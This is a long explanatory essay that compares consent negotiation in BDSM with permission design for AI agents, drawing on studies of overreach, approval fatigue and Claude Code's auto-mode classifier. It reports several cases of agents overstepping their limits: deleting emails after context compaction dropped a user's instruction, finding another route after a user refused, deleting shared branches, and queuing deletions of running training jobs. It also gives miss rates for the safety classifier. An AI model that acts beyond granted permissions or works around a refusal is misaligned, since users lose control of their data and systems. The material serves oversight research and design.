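Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, the desktop agent Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. These were better at letting users revise permissions, but tended towards one of two extremes. The ChatGPT chatbot asked for approval of every action that fell under a permission, and users could not grant the permission in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser.

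Claude's chatbot once created an email draft without asking, although it had a setting called "Needs approval". According to the browser's technical log, the software had marked the action as not requiring approval, and Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the request. A draft is harmless, but a user who had chosen that setting would reasonably have expected to be asked first. The researchers could test these products only from the outside, and companies may have changed them since.

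### What people rule out

Software practitioners have more experience than most people in setting limits for agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About half said they set constraints in advance. One described directories the agent can't touch and commands it can't use.

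Their answers fit fairly well into the categories of a negotiation. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and more than 80% were more willing when the access had clear bounds or the agent worked in an isolated environment. Deletion was a soft limit for the 69% who were less likely to allow it and a hard limit for the 23% who would never allow it. The most common hard limits were sensitive data (62%), email and other personal information (59%), and full administrator rights (56%), so a majority of these professionals would refuse an inbox agent the email access it needs to work.

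The answers are volunteers' own accounts of what they do, and the interviews show that good boundaries don't prevent every problem. One participant gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others, which its permissions allowed but the task didn't include. Another participant refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and found another way to proceed. Salerno and colleagues conclude that users need two kinds of "no", one for a specific action and one for a whole approach. For example, a user might refuse to let an agent open a password file, or might forbid any approach that depends on having the password.

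People without a software background seem reluctant to commit in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participants. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

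The group with its own rules blocked 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided every action and 54% for the group with the AI reviewer, though the difference from the AI reviewer was not statistically significant after correction. The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were "ask", which only postpones the decision, and people then approved most of what they saw. The study was a simulation with no real money or mail at stake, so people may have approved more than they would at home. Still, it shows a weakness in using "ask" as a soft limit, because "ask" doesn't record the kind of condition that partners in a scene work out while calm.

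### Limits that vanish in compaction

Even a clear limit can disappear during a run if it exists only in the agent's working text. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this with seven models and nine rules. Each run gave the agent a rule, then a long stretch of harmless work, then a request that would break the rule. In one scenario, the agent may not email anyone outside the company and is later asked to send a contract to an outside lawyer. With the full text in view, no model broke a rule. After a single compaction, models broke the rule in 30% of runs, with rates from 0% for one model to 59% for two others.

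Agents broke the rule because the summary omitted it, not because the text was shorter. Three AI judges checked 81 of the compacted runs and found violations in 40% of those whose summary omitted the rule and in none of those whose summary kept it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a loss-of-control rate of 87% when the summary left out the limits and zero when it preserved them.

Compaction mainly endangers limits specific to one user or organisation, such as an instruction to wait for approval. Chen found that violations of such limits, including a $100 spending cap, rose by 50 percentage points after compaction. Violations of norms that models learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only six points.

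In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an inbox experiment that was prompted by the OpenClaw case and used almost the same instruction. Their agent could list, read and delete emails, but the user asked only for suggestions. Once the working text passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), the harness compacted it. A scripted message such as "continue" told the agent to go on but did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction and deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards.

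Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the limit, and in two of the 25 where it had kept it. When the researchers had the user repeat the limit straight after compaction, deletions fell from 30 sessions in 100 to 13. The experiment makes Yue's explanation of her own case more plausible, because the same mechanism produced the same result under controlled conditions, but it can't show what happened on her computer.

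Estimates of how often limits disappear vary widely. In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different limits into long conversations and found that summaries kept 17% of them on average. In one setup, calling the limit important raised the share from 24% to 38%. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that summaries in 44 real coding sessions kept 81% of 269 user instructions. Wang and colleagues counted only limits, mostly used smaller models, and mentioned each limit once, early in a long text. Salle and colleagues counted every kind of instruction, including descriptions of what to build.

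Salle and colleagues found that summaries had dropped 6% of the feature requirements but 37% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the work. An agent can also recover a forgotten feature by looking at its own files, but a file it was told to leave alone looks like any other file.

Losses also accumulate, because each summary builds on the last. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and two by the tenth, even though the harness had instructed the model to include constraints in the summary. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped half a rule per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates may be out of date. The researchers did not measure whether the losses in real sessions led to worse results.

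The obvious remedy is to store limits outside the summary. Chen reinserted the rule after every compaction, using about 47 tokens, and violations returned to zero. Rules in the system message, which holds standing instructions that many harnesses preserve intact, were also safe. Wang and colleagues used a small model to copy limits from each user message to a separate list, which preserved more than 90% of them. Some products already do part of this. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code reloads most of its startup material after compaction, so a limit in a startup instruction file is more likely to survive than one typed into the chat.

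All these remedies repeat the limit to the model, but the model still has to follow it. The 13 sessions in which an agent deleted mail despite a fresh reminder are a good reason to have the harness enforce any important limit.

### Approvals that outlast the task

Permissions can also last too long. Agreement to one scene does not carry over to the next, so partners who play together every week still have to ask each time. Software, by contrast, tends to store approvals so that users don't have to answer the same question again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that approvals stored by production coding agents can remain valid across later tasks and sessions.

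When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to revoke an agent's access to a folder. A new session started without the old permissions, but the earlier session stayed in the history and still had its access if the user reopened it. The only remedies they found were to change settings in the operating system or uninstall the app.

*Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes tying each temporary permission to the part of the task that justifies it. In its worked example, a coding agent must add a time limit to one file and extend the change to a second. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it reaches the step that connects the two files, it requests access to the second and gets it, because a rule written beforehand allows this. The harness withdraws that access once the step is complete. The agent also asks for packaging notes, which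 no part of the task requires, and the harness refuses.

The agent in this design can request a permission that somebody has already defined but cannot create a new one. This is close to the rule against widening a scene, except that the permission also begins and ends within the task. In a scene, the partners would have discussed the second file only at the start. The scheme depends on someone knowing in advance which steps the job will involve, which is easier for a small change to a program than for "sort out my inbox".

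### When a yes covers too much

An agent can also exceed an approval that is real and recent. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a software project and can be stored on the user's own computer or on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else.

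Claude Code's auto mode is meant to catch these actions without asking the user each time. Harmless actions such as reading files run without a check, as do edits within the project, which the user can review and undo. A second AI model, the classifier, judges the rest. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. The classifier's instructions resemble opt-in negotiation in that they treat anything the agent chose on its own initiative as unauthorised until the user approves it.

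Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and it let about nine (17%) through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, and the sample contains only overreach that somebody noticed. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. A stricter first stage missed fewer of the 52 but would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, so Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce interruptions.

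In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger that the action would delete something or overwrite shared history, but misclassified something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of changes to the code, has not mentioned overwriting the shared record of those changes. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that single approval as a general one. NCSF's best practices rule out the same inference by not accepting past behaviour as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

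Delegation makes the error easier to make. A subagent receives its assignment as though a user had written it, so anything the first agent included appears to have the user's approval. Auto mode therefore checks the assignment before handing it over, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user said.

### A limit sheet for an inbox agent

The negotiated limits could be recorded in a document that both the user and the harness can read. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that each permission specify the resource, the allowed operation, any bounds on amounts or values, when it expires, whether the agent may pass it on, and what approval it needs. It also recommends translating the user's plain-language request into rules that the user can review.

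Suppose a user has 9,000 unread messages and wants an agent to clear out old newsletters by Friday evening. The following sheet combines parts that the studies above support, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Action | Status | What the harness does | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sender, subject and date; add labels | Allowed | Runs the action | Friday, 6 p.m. |
| Archive newsletters older than 90 days | Allowed, up to 50 at a time | Checks type, age and number, then runs the action | Friday, 6 p.m. |
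| Move messages to the trash | Soft limit | Pauses and shows the user the messages | Once those messages have moved |
| Unsubscribe from a mailing list | Soft limit | Pauses and names the list | After one use |
| Open the folders "Medical" and "Legal" | Hard limit | Refuses | No permission to expire |
| Delete permanently or empty the trash | Hard limit | Refuses | No permission to expire |
| Send, reply or forward | Hard limit | Refuses | No permission to expire |
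| Start a subagent, or do anything not listed | Hard limit | Refuses and records the attempt | No permission to expire |

The user gets to this sheet by working through the steps of a negotiation. The aim sets the allowed actions. Disclosure produces the two closed folders, because the user knows that they hold the only copies of some documents and the agent doesn't. The ban on emptying the trash works as a requirement limit, since the user agrees to removals only if they stay reversible. (Many mail services empty the trash themselves after a month or so, which the user should check.)

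On Wednesday the harness compacts the working text, and the summary reduces the task to "delete old promotional mail". The agent tries to move 200 messages to the trash. The harness finds no permission for this and shows the user the list. It also puts a copy of the sheet back into the working text so that the agent doesn't keep proposing things it can't do.

The user selects 40 messages and approves moving them. The permission covers only those messages and ends once the agent has moved them, so the agent can't use it to move another message later. If the user types "yes, clean up the rest too", the harness shows the next list for approval instead of treating the reply as permission, because each approval must apply to specific messages.

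Later the agent reports that it could clear many more newsletters if it were allowed to write to the senders. Sending is a hard limit, so the user gets no button to approve it. They can still change the sheet, but under a version of the rule against widening, new restrictions apply at once and new permissions take effect only in the next run. This delay will sometimes annoy users, and one who has to restart a job twice may allow far too much the third time. Only a trial with real users could show whether the delay prevents more harm than it causes.

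The sheet uses operations, folders, dates and numbers because ordinary code can check them. Broader categories need an AI model to interpret them, which introduces errors. For the same study, Yan built software that sorted agents' tools into categories such as spending and deleting. In a simulation of "never" rules, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden category.

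Even a "newsletter" is hard for the harness to identify reliably. It can look for the hidden header that most mailing lists add to their messages, but some bills and appointment reminders carry that header too. So does a friend's monthly letter to a dozen people, which the user may not think to exclude until it appears in a batch of fifty.

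## Checking in during the work

If a friend's letter slips into a batch of fifty newsletters that an agent is about to delete, it survives only if the agent shows the user the batch and the user actually looks at it. An agent that never asks will make mistakes its user would have caught, but if it asks all the time, the user may stop reading. Tops have to strike the same balance in a scene, though they can see and touch the person they are asking.

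### How tops check in

In the simplest check-in, the top asks "colour?" and the bottom answers green, yellow or red. This takes a second or two and lets both stay in their roles. If the bottom won't be able to speak, the partners agree on gestures beforehand. SexInfo Online's *A Guide to Safe BDSM Practices* suggests rapid blinking or dropping an object in place of a safeword. For a check-in, the top may squeeze the bottom's hand and wait for a squeeze in return.

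The top can do much of the checking without asking questions. The Hotline's *Healthy BDSM Relationships Are Possible* (2017), a page from an American domestic violence helpline, lists shallow breathing, held breath, hyperventilation, cold hands and feet, and changes in how quickly the bottom reacts as signs to watch for. The top remains responsible for the bottom's well-being even if the bottom never uses the safeword, since a person deep in a scene may be unable to use it. A change in posture is less alarming, but Feeld's *How to set and communicate boundaries before entering a Dom/sub dynamic*, a guide from a dating company, treats it as a reason to ask.

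Consent Academy's *Best Practices for Consensual Kink* recommends check-ins throughout any scene, in addition to safewords. Many tops check in when changing activities, since the scene pauses then anyway and the next part brings new risks. Partners can also agree on the timing in advance, and some negotiation checklists cover which activities the top should check in about.

In BDSM, a careful top who asks and gets no answer stops to find out why rather than taking the silence as a yes.

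### Whether asking spoils the mood

In KQED's *Lessons From The Kink Community About Sex And Consent*, one practitioner says that negotiating in detail can itself be sexy. Outsiders often expect all this asking to be a nuisance, which the practitioner attributes to "a real failure in the imagination."

Harris, Morgenroth and colleagues (2023) surveyed 388 people online, including 116 members of the BDSM community, for *Sexual Consent Norms in a Sexually Diverse Sample*. Participants rated six statements, for example that it is disruptive to discuss what is acceptable during sex, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). BDSM members averaged 2.37 and people who belonged to no sexual minority averaged 2.79, a small but statistically significant difference. Both groups mostly disagreed that such talk was disruptive.

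BDSM members were also more likely to think that people in their circles ask for consent. They did not differ from the others on whether people should ask, and the evidence on what they do is weak. The researchers asked participants to describe their most recent sex with a new partner, without mentioning consent in the prompt, and then coded whether each participant described asking for it. Among BDSM members 40% did, compared with 25% of the majority group. That difference was significant without controls, but not after controlling for political views or number of partners. The descriptions covered ordinary sex rather than scenes, and some people may have asked for consent without mentioning it, so we can't tell from the survey how often tops check in.

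A larger survey fits the reputation of BDSM communities even less well. In *Running the Yellow Light*, a master's thesis at Trent University in Canada, Johnson (2025) compared 774 practitioners who take part in a community, 159 who practise privately and 185 non-practitioners. The private practitioners reported the most verbal communication, and community members scored about the same as non-practitioners, though the differences were very small. Johnson had expected community members to communicate most directly, since they see others negotiate and can learn from it. Johnson suspects the differences come more from relationships than from training, because private practitioners mostly play with one long-term partner.

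Role made a much larger difference, with dominants reporting less verbal communication than submissives or people who switch between the roles. The questionnaire covered sexual communication in general, not check-ins, but the result is uncomfortable because the dominant partner is usually the top, who ought to be asking. Johnson attributes the difference to submissives often being responsible for setting limits and calling a stop. A designer who lets an agent run until somebody interrupts it also puts that responsibility on the person instead of the agent.

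One of Johnson's participants would rather "give blanket consent up front" than have constant questions interrupt the play. Many people who work with coding agents come to feel the same way.

### When Claude Code asks and when its users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks something, or is interrupted. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so most users were not leaving the agent alone for long. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

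By default, Claude Code asked for approval before acting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had all its actions approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A beginner who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but the company also gives other possible reasons. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings pushed beginners towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it. And an interruption is evidence that somebody was watching only during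 that turn, so we can't tell from interruptions whether anybody was watching during the other 91%.

Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So people may interrupt less as an agent improves, even if experience with a given agent leads them to interrupt more.

The agent also stops without being told to. On the most complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Users interrupted more on complex tasks too, but their interruptions rose more slowly than the agent's questions. A Claude model sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason, and these were the most common:

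| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
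| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in nine of the agent's stops was a request for permission. In most of the others, the agent needed information that the user had. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context, which the agent could sometimes have asked for first.

These figures don't measure whether Claude's questions were useful. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as the planning mode affect how often it stops. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so they relied on the model's classifications. All the data come from one company, and the sessions were overwhelmingly software work, where a user can run the result to see if it works. People who delegate legal or medical work can't check it as easily and may supervise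 it differently.

Anthropic also examined agents that other companies run on its models. It found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, though both figures are probably too high because the model used to detect human involvement sometimes found it where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise complex work less closely, and it becomes more important that the agent asks at the right time.

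### Approval fatigue

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. These rates are consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after approving many requests in a row, but they don't prove it. Most requests are harmless, and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. To find out whether people read the prompts, a researcher has to plant one that they should refuse.

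Anthropic ran a coding study through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid testers. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

Testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the faster and less careful ones.

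The AI reviewer in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It caught 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers caught six that it had let through. Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. A developer on a real project might read more carefully, or less carefully after months of harmless prompts.

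In a weblog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Willison accepts that people can't stay alert while approving an action every few steps. He points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of the announcement's separate claim that auto mode stopped all 720 attempts to hijack the agent through text planted in the material it reads.

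Most independent evidence on fatigue is self-reported. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of the software practitioners who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Most (77%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is encouraging if true, but nearly all the Anthropic testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

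People did much better in Yan's simulation, where those who decided every action blocked 60% of the overreach. But more than a third of the actions overstepped, so participants met a bad request every two or three actions and had good reason to keep checking. Anthropic's study had only one bad request in a whole session. Real work is probably more like Anthropic's study, so people get little practice at refusing bad requests.

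Many users get rid of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) to run without asking. Nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Without an automatic reviewer, these users' commands would often run with no review.

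Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the sample includes only flagged sessions, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the users or their tasks.

### When a question is worth asking

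A question costs something every time and helps only when the user would have caught a mistake. Suppose an agent is about to take a step, and let

- *p* be the chance that the step is harmful,
- *L* the loss if a harmful step goes ahead,
- *c* the cost of asking, and
- *s* the share of harmful steps that the user would catch when asked.

If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is *p·L*. If it asks, the user pays *c* for certain, and the harmful steps that the user misses still go ahead, so the expected cost is *c* + (1 − *s*)·*p·L*. Asking is cheaper when

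*c* + (1 − *s*)·*p·L* < *p·L*, which simplifies to *s·p·L* > *c*.

This is ordinary decision analysis, and it is only as good as the numbers that go into it. Suppose one step in fifty is harmful (*p* = 2%), repairing the damage takes 500 minutes, and a question costs the user two minutes, including the time to get back to other work. The expected loss without a question is ten minutes. How much of it a question saves depends on who answers:

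| Person answering | Harmful steps caught (*s*) | Minutes saved (*s·p·L*) | After subtracting the two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fully attentive user | 100% | 10 | 8 |
| Yan's participants, deciding every action | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| Anthropic's testers early in a session | about 17% | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | 1.36 | −0.64 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 0.5 | −1.5 |

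With these numbers, a question is worth asking only if the user catches at least one in five harmful steps. The testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer than that even when they were most alert.

For a single click, the table overstates the time an inattentive user spends. Somebody who clicks "approve" without reading spends perhaps five seconds, and saving 1.36 minutes is easily worth that. But the agent also has to wait for the click, which can take hours if the user is out, and the prompt may break the user's concentration on something else. It may also lower *s* for every later prompt. If attention falls as it did in Anthropic's study, from 17% to 5%, fifty questions about harmless steps reduce the value of a later question about a risky one from 1.7 minutes to 0.5.

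A prompt by itself is poor protection against very large losses. If the harm would take 50,000 minutes to repair, the expected loss is 1,000 minutes, and asking the average tester reduces it by 136. Under the rule, the agent should ask, since 136 is far more than two, but 864 minutes of expected loss remain. The harness should block such a step or make it reversible, because adding a prompt instead mostly shifts the blame to the user.

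People may also misjudge which steps an agent should ask about. Johnson had participants rate a range of sexual and BDSM activities for the likelihood of harm, the severity of harm and the importance of consent. For the riskier activities, participants rated consent as more important when they thought harm was more likely, but severity had no separate effect. The finding is tentative because they rated consent as highly important for almost every activity. If users of agents judge similarly, they will take too much care over steps that often go slightly wrong, and too little over steps that rarely go wrong but do lasting damage when they do.

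### Fewer questions, in better places

The rule favours questions before irreversible steps, because *L* is largest there. Such steps seem to be rare. In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8% of tool calls by other companies' agents appeared irreversible, though this estimate again depends on a model's judgement of each action. If an agent asked before each irreversible call and nowhere else, the user would answer about one question for every 125 actions, which is a very different job from approving every action. An agent that handles correspondence would ask more often, since a sent email can't be recalled.

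Often the best way for an agent to avoid having to ask the user is to limit the damage a mistake would do. For example, it can move a message to the trash instead of deleting it, or back up a file before changing it. Once a step is reversible, the agent can take it without asking, provided that the user has allowed that kind of step.

Other questions can go to an automatic reviewer. At 89%, auto mode would save 8.9 of the ten minutes in the example while taking almost none of the user's time. It does less well on real overreach, where it sometimes misjudges what the user has approved. No reviewer can determine which of two acceptable designs the user would prefer, or whether a newsletter has sentimental value to them. This suggests leaving recognisably dangerous commands to software and reserving the user's attention for questions of preference and scope, which already make up much of what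 Claude Code asks about.

Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who treated the placement of confirmation checkpoints within a task as a scheduling problem. The 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to the existing systems' approach of confirming everything at the end. This resembles the top's habit of pausing between activities. A user who checks an agent's sorting rules before it applies them to 9,000 messages has much less to undo than one who sees the result afterwards.

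People also seem to engage more with some kinds of questions than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans and 3% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to revise it, which must explain part of the gap, so 39% isn't a measure of *s*. But a plan also describes the work in terms the user cares about, while a permission prompt may show a line of code. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts make clear what an action will do and whether the user can reverse it. A user can judge a prompt like "Move these 40 messages to the trash, where they stay for 30 days."

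Another approach is to let the software learn when to ask. Salerno and colleagues mention Hedwig, a system that adjusts how often a coding agent seeks input based on the developer's earlier decisions and feedback. This could spare people many pointless prompts. But a tired user may approve everything, and a system that learns from approvals can't easily distinguish fatigue from trust. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. The user's refusals and later complaints about mistakes are probably better evidence of what they want.

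### Stopping without being asked

A top who notices that a partner's hands are cold checks in without waiting for a safeword. An agent usually can't observe its user this way, but it can observe the work, where some signs might serve a similar purpose, though only by analogy. For example, a step may affect far more items than the request implied, or the same action may fail repeatedly. In one incident that Anthropic describes, Claude tried to shut down processes on about two thousand pods (small units of running software) during a long session and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. An action on that scale is a good reason for an agent to pause, even if it believes it has permission.

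Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same. But a model that is confidently wrong won't ask, so the harness also needs rules for when to stop. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason and lets it look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it brings in the user. If Claude Code is running without a screen and has nobody to ask, it ends the program instead, according to Anthropic. The exact limits are a design choice, but repeated blocks are a sensible trigger because an agent that keeps proposing forbidden steps has probably misunderstood the job.

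The agent also needs a rule for what to do while it waits for an answer. In a BDSM scene, a top can stop at once when the bottom doesn't answer, because both are in the room and a short pause does little harm. An agent that did the same could lose a whole night of work over one question sent at eleven in the evening. But it shouldn't treat silence as consent either, because the user may not have read the question. A reasonable compromise is to set aside the step it asked about and continue only with work that the user has already allowed and can undo.

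Reversible work can still be hard to undo when there is a lot of it. A user can remove one wrong label in a second, but removing 9,000 is impractical unless the agent has kept a record that lets the harness reverse the whole batch. Some steps are also reversible only for a limited time. If the agent moves messages to the trash on the first night of a long holiday, they may be permanently deleted before the user returns. The agent should also prefer tasks that don't depend on the unanswered question, because if it guesses the answer, the user may have to discard all the work based on that guess.

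Suppose the inbox agent from the limit sheet asks on Wednesday night whether it may move 40 messages to the trash, and the user has gone to bed. The agent can go on labelling and archiving old newsletters, which the sheet allows and the user can reverse. It shouldn't repeat the question every hour, because a person who wakes up to eight identical requests may well approve the last one just to clear the screen. If the user hasn't answered by Friday evening, the job ends and the 40 messages stay in the inbox.

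## Signals to stop, slow down or change course

Leaving forty messages in an inbox does no harm, but when an agent is already doing the wrong thing, the user has to interrupt it while it works, which is harder. People in a BDSM scene can have the same difficulty, and they may not be able to use "no" or "stop" as a signal because those words are already part of the role-play.

When "no" and "stop" are part of a role-play, the bottom can use a safeword such as "red" to show that they really want to stop. The top still has to act on it, and not every top does. The National Coalition for Sexual Freedom's *Consent Violations Survey* (2019) cites a 2012 survey in which a third of respondents said that someone had violated a negotiated limit, ignored their safeword, or both.

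### What makes a safeword work

Partners choose a safeword that is unlikely to come up in the scene, to avoid saying it by accident. They also prefer a short one, since "red" is easier to say under strain than a full sentence. They agree on the word beforehand and may try it out once, so that nobody uses it for the first time in an emergency.

*How safe is BDSM?* (Schori, Jackowski and Schön, 2021), a review of deaths written by forensic doctors at the University of Bern, counts prearranged gestures as safewords. People who may be unable to speak need such a gesture. Dropping a held object has an advantage over any word because a person who faints will also drop the object.

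Either partner may use the signal. Tops also get tired, frightened or hurt, and they may see a danger that the bottom can't. Whoever calls a stop doesn't have to explain why at that moment, and the other person shouldn't argue or sulk. If safewords regularly lead to quarrels, people learn not to use them. The partners can discuss the reason once both have calmed down.

The traffic-light colours provide a graded signal. They have become so standard that many communities treat them as a "house safeword", a term used by Schori and colleagues. Everyone at an event recognises "red", including people who took no part in the negotiation. Some practitioners add further colours, such as blue for a medical emergency, but each one is another thing to remember.

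### When the signal doesn't come

In many scenes nobody uses the safeword, according to GoodTherapy's *Safe, Sane, and Consensual*, a guide for the general public. Usually this means things went well, but it may also mean the bottom was unable to use the word or didn't feel free to.

*Consensual BDSM Facilitates Role-Specific Altered States of Consciousness*, a small 2017 experiment by Ambler, Lee and colleagues, is the best-known evidence on inability. The researchers studied experienced practitioners before and after a scene. According to Quartz's *Kinky sex lifts our consciousness into a heightened state of “flow”*, the 14 volunteers were aged 23 to 64, and all were willing to take either role, so the researchers could assign roles at random. The volunteers took the Stroop test, in which colour names appear in the wrong colour (the word "red" in blue ink, say) and the task is to name the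 ink colour. To answer quickly, a person has to suppress the habit of reading the word.

People in the receiving role did worse on the test. In Live Science's *The New Yoga?*, Ambler links the lower scores to temporarily reduced activity in a part of the brain that supports executive control and working memory. The researchers inferred this from the test and didn't measure brain activity. If they are right, this matters for safewords, because the bottom has to notice that something is wrong, remember the word, and break off what they are doing.

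In *The Effects of Consensual Pain*, a follow-up student paper from the same university, Erickson looked for the same effect in 11 clients, five artists and six onlookers at a tattoo parlour. Stroop scores didn't change in any group, which gives some reason for caution. But getting a tattoo is different from being in a scene, and this sample was small too, so the question remains open.

Pain may also be a late warning. *Beyond pain* (Wuyts, De Neef and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 couples, recruited for a BDSM interaction, with people who had no interest in BDSM. A related summary, *BDSM* (Wuyts, 2022), reports that the interaction temporarily raised the submissive partners' pain thresholds. A bottom who waits until something hurts as much as it normally would may therefore wait too long.

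The evidence on unwillingness to use a safeword is mostly anecdotal. *The Truth About Accidents and Injuries in Kink & BDSM*, a web page of practitioners' accounts, lists newcomers not realising they could say no among the most frequent problems. GoodTherapy advises people to ask themselves whether they are taking part because they enjoy it or because they feel guilty and obliged. Someone who feels obliged, or who fears disappointing a partner, could plausibly put off using a safeword, but it is hard to say how often this happens.

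Research on sex in general gives a firmer reason not to read silence as consent. *Assessing the Within-Person Variability of Internal and External Sexual Consent* cites earlier work which found that passive behaviour, such as not resisting or not saying no, was unrelated to how willing people felt. Yet some students interviewed for *UK and Australian University Students’ Perceptions of the Nature of Sexual Assault* treated the absence of a "no" as agreement, and one was confident that "if someone didn't want it, you would be able to tell".

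A safeword can do little once a person loses the ability to signal. Schori and colleagues found 17 published deaths, 15 of them from strangulation, which can leave a person unable to speak and then unconscious. In one case, the partners reportedly had not agreed on a safeword. The other 16 reports have no information about safewords. It is impossible to tell from these records whether a safeword would have helped.

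A user may be busy or asleep when something goes wrong with an agent. Even when users see the problem, the prospect of losing, say, three hours of work probably discourages them from stopping the agent early.

By analogy with the dropped object, a harness could require the user to renew the agent's permission periodically, and pause the work when no renewal arrives. This would be a nuisance for an overnight job that only sorts and labels mail, but it makes more sense when each hour of unwatched work could do irreversible damage.

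### Asking a running agent to stop

Yue told her agent in plain words to stop, and the agent was not role-playing. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested how agents respond to such a message under controlled conditions.

The paper proposes a standard notice that a server could send to any agent connected to it. The notice starts with a fixed code that software can recognise and continues in ordinary English. Its "halt" version tells the agent to stop issuing commands, report what it has done, and return control to its operator. Under the proposed rules, the agent may not continue just because its task is unfinished.

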